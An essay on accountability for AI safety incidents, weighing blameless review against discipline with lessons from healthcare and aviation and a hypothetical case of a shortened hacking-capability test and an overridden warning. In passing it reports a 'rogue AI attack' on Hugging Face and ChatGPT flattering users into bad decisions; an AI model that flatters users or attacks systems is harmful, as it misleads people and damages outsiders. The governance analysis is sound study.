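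AI companies have no equivalent protection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that uncertainty about liability can discourage them from reporting fully. The Linux Foundation, a software non-profit, has proposed an exchange called SAFE for sharing AI incidents. Accascina objects that the participating organisations would control it and governments would only observe, so no neutral public body would fill NASA's role. A reader replied that lawmakers would be unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after the break-ins of 2026. That is probably right, but lawmakers could keep a company fully liable and still protect an engineer there who reports her own mistake.

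### Exclusion, victims and payers

No regulator can strike off an AI executive, since the job needs no licence. England's scheme for barring hospital managers has not started, so it is untested as an alternative. An AI company can dismiss executives but cannot stop rivals from hiring them. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose their employers and leave companies they think are careless about safety. This puts some pressure on careless companies, but the demand for talent would also help a dismissed executive find another job.

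Disclosure works best when the company knows whom it has harmed. OpenAI could call Hugging Face, but it could not identify everyone who made a bad decision because ChatGPT flattered them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unsolved how to count harm spread across many people and whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. Communication-and-resolution programs could therefore suit data leaks and break-ins, but they offer little to people who do not know that a model harmed them.

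Financial penalties are the hardest to copy. Medicare ranks hospitals and can cut its payments to them, but regulators have no such payments to AI companies to cut, and there are too few leading developers to rank. California can fine a company for failing to report an incident, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the state's law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The paper proposes requiring developers that keep their practices closed to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. This would give them a reason to be more open, but a developer might be unable to prove that a criminal had used someone else's model.

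England's experience with never events suggests limiting fines to hazards that a company can remove altogether. An AI company can disconnect a security test from the internet, much as hospitals removed their air fittings, so a regulator could fairly fine it for leaving the test connected. Fining a company each time its model produces harmful output would be much harder to justify, since no available safeguard reliably prevents that.

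### A hypothetical release

A hypothetical company requires a 48-hour test of whether each new model will help strangers break into computers. An engineer enters 48 as the time limit without realising that the software counts in minutes. The test stops after 48 minutes, and the dashboard shows it as complete.

The team lead must check the results before release but approves them without looking. He skipped the test for the last two models. A safety researcher notices that the test run was short and emails the executive in charge, asking for two more days. The executive keeps the launch date. A week later, criminals use the model to steal records from a dental clinic that was never a customer of the company.

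A purely blameless review might read:

> The test stopped early because the time-limit field did not show its unit. The dashboard showed an incomplete test as complete. The approval page did not require anyone to open the results. Concerns about the test's length did not lead to a delay.

All of this is true, and engineers could fix the field, the dashboard and the approval page within days. But a reader would not learn that the same person had skipped the test twice before, or that someone with the power to delay the launch had declined to.

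An AI company could add two separate review tracks. In the conduct track, people from outside the team judge whether anyone knowingly broke a rule or took an unjustifiable risk, using evidence they gather themselves. In the decision track, reviewers record who had authority, what they knew, what alternatives they had and why they chose as they did. This record goes to the board and contains no verdict on anyone's character.

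| Person | What the conduct track adds | What the decision track adds |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | An honest error that a competent colleague could easily have made, so no sanction | Who approved a tool with no unit on the field, and whether anyone had reported the problem |
| Team lead | Whether he knew the rule, had enough time and computers to follow it, and had received a warning about the earlier skips | Who accepted two earlier models without test results |
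| Executive | Whether he understood the warning, and whether company rules allowed him to launch anyway | The email, his reply, the cost of a two-day delay and his reasons for refusing it |

The engineer's case is easy to judge, but the team lead's depends on facts that aren't in the release records. If the test needed computers that his team could never get, Reason would call the violation system-induced. If he could have run the test and a manager had already explained the danger to him, coaching him again would probably achieve little.

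The executive's case is the hardest because he may have broken no rule. After the email, he can't easily say that nobody told him, but he could have honestly thought that earlier tests were reassuring enough. Barkett and colleagues found that in each of the disasters they studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers followed proper procedures in overruling them. An investigator looking only for violations would have missed the most important decisions, so the decision track probably matters more than the conduct track, especially for senior people.

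### How far reviews should stay blameless

The best argument for blameless review is that companies need honest accounts from staff. Logs would show that the engineer typed 48, but only she can explain that she thought the field was in hours. Staff also notice things that logs don't record, such as the OpenAI testers' feeling that a model was slightly off. They may keep these impressions to themselves if a wrong or late guess could count against them.

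The rules are also immature. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, says that AI developers are still in the early stages of building ways to share information and report incidents. A company that strictly enforced this year's tests might punish an engineer who had correctly seen that a new model made one of them worthless. Barkett and colleagues add that the *Challenger* failure did not require bad motives at NASA, since the people who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe. They doubt that new rules or accountability mechanisms would be enough on their own to prevent that kind of drift.

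These are good reasons to excuse errors and reasonable disagreements, but much weaker reasons to excuse someone who keeps skipping a test he accepts is necessary or who ignores a warning he has read. The aviation scheme has always limited immunity to inadvertent violations. An AI company that cites aviation as its model should adopt that limit.

Harm to outsiders is another reason for limits. An employer and its engineers can agree to forgive each other's mistakes, and customers can at least take their business elsewhere, but the dental clinic never agreed to anything. Its losses do not make the engineer more culpable, though, and punishing her for them would repeat the mistake of the Dallas hospital that gave nurses penalty points according to the harm they caused. The clinic's position better supports telling it what happened, compensating it and letting someone outside the company check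 the account.

Kroll and colleagues describe a partial precedent in software engineering. Many companies set a limit on a service's downtime in advance, and delay new features once the service reaches it. Leaders can usually override the delay, but engineers deliberately make this difficult and require a postmortem afterwards. The same rule would have required a review of the executive's decision even if nothing had gone wrong. This approach works for downtime partly because outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure will have to come from outside the company.

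### When a case should leave the blameless track

The company should publish its limits before an incident, so that staff know what they risk by speaking. Healthcare's experience suggests four grounds for opening a conduct inquiry:

- someone intended harm, or hid or falsified what happened;
- someone knowingly skipped a required safety step again, after a manager had explained the danger and removed any obstacle to following the rule;
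- someone with authority overrode a written safety warning without recording their reasons;
- someone retaliated against a person who had raised a concern.

The engineer would stay on the blameless track. The team lead would leave it only if he had skipped testing before and somebody had spoken to him about it. If nobody had noticed the first time, somebody should speak to him now, and the company should find out why nobody objected when it released two untested models. The executive would leave the blameless track if he had simply ignored the email.

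Different people should run the safety inquiry and the conduct inquiry, and the conduct inquiry should not use the safety interviews. A company can promise this internally but, like an NHS hospital, it cannot promise to keep the interviews from a court. Each rule that carries a sanction should also have an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to check regularly whether the rule is still useful.

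### Who should receive a warning that managers decline

Barkett and colleagues propose that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to people outside the management chain that is under pressure to launch. Before the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof was on the engineers who wanted to delay. They had to show that the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The researcher in the invented case was in the same position, even though the test meant to provide evidence of safety was unfinished.

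*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out who could receive such a warning from outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Staff could use the same route.

1. A named senior employee responsible for safety receives the concern and must oversee the response. This is simple, but that person may lack the power to delay a launch or have reasons to play the problem down.
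2. The board or another oversight body receives serious or unresolved concerns. Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples.
3. A government body receives exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety. Companies may be less willing to admit evaluators who can do this.

Charnock and colleagues do not specify what should trigger each step. Under one workable rule, if an executive rejected a researcher's written warning about a required safety test, the warning and the reply would go automatically to the oversight body, and the company would delay the launch until that body replied. The researcher would not have to decide whether to go over the executive's head, a step that hospital staff often put off until they have proof.

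If one warning in 20 were right and each led to a two-day pause, the company would lose 38 days to false alarms for every real problem it caught. That delay would be reasonable for catching a model that could help criminals break into clinics, but too long for catching a spelling mistake in a menu, so the rule should cover only tests that the company has designated as essential.

The board at the Countess of Chester heard about the deaths and still accepted the executives' plan, so an internal oversight body may not be enough. An outside evaluator should also receive a copy. In March 2026 a METR evaluator spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and the company fixed one fault within a day. But according to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public report describes no formal route the evaluator could have used if Anthropic had refused.

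The evaluator also needs to choose what to examine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June alert, after which on-call staff advised against stopping the test.

### How much healthcare evidence supports each choice

| Design choice | Evidence from healthcare | Strength |
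|---|---|---|
| Separate fact-finding from discipline | Immunity increased reporting in aviation, but no good study compares hospitals that separate the two with hospitals that don't | Moderate for reporting, weak for safety |
| Remove obstacles before penalising anyone | Hand hygiene improved greatly at eight hospitals that fixed local causes, with no comparison group | Moderate |
| Begin with a conversation and escalate slowly | Vanderbilt's results are encouraging, but its studies had no comparison group | Weak to moderate |
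| Remove people who keep breaking rules | Almost nobody has tested suspensions | Very weak |
| Send declined warnings outside the management chain | Chester and Bristol show the danger of leaving them with executives, but no study shows that another route protects patients | Case histories only |
| Tell outsiders about harm and compensate them | Hospitals with such programs did no worse on claims and costs than similar hospitals | Moderate on cost, very weak on safety |
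| Fine companies for bad outcomes | The best studies of Medicare's penalties found little or no effect on harm | Fairly strong evidence against expecting much |

The evidence is weakest for the choices that would most affect the team lead and the executive. An AI company could gather better evidence at little expense by first introducing the rule on declined warnings in randomly chosen teams. It could then compare those teams with the rest on how many warnings staff raised, how many launches managers delayed, and how often later tests confirmed the warnings.
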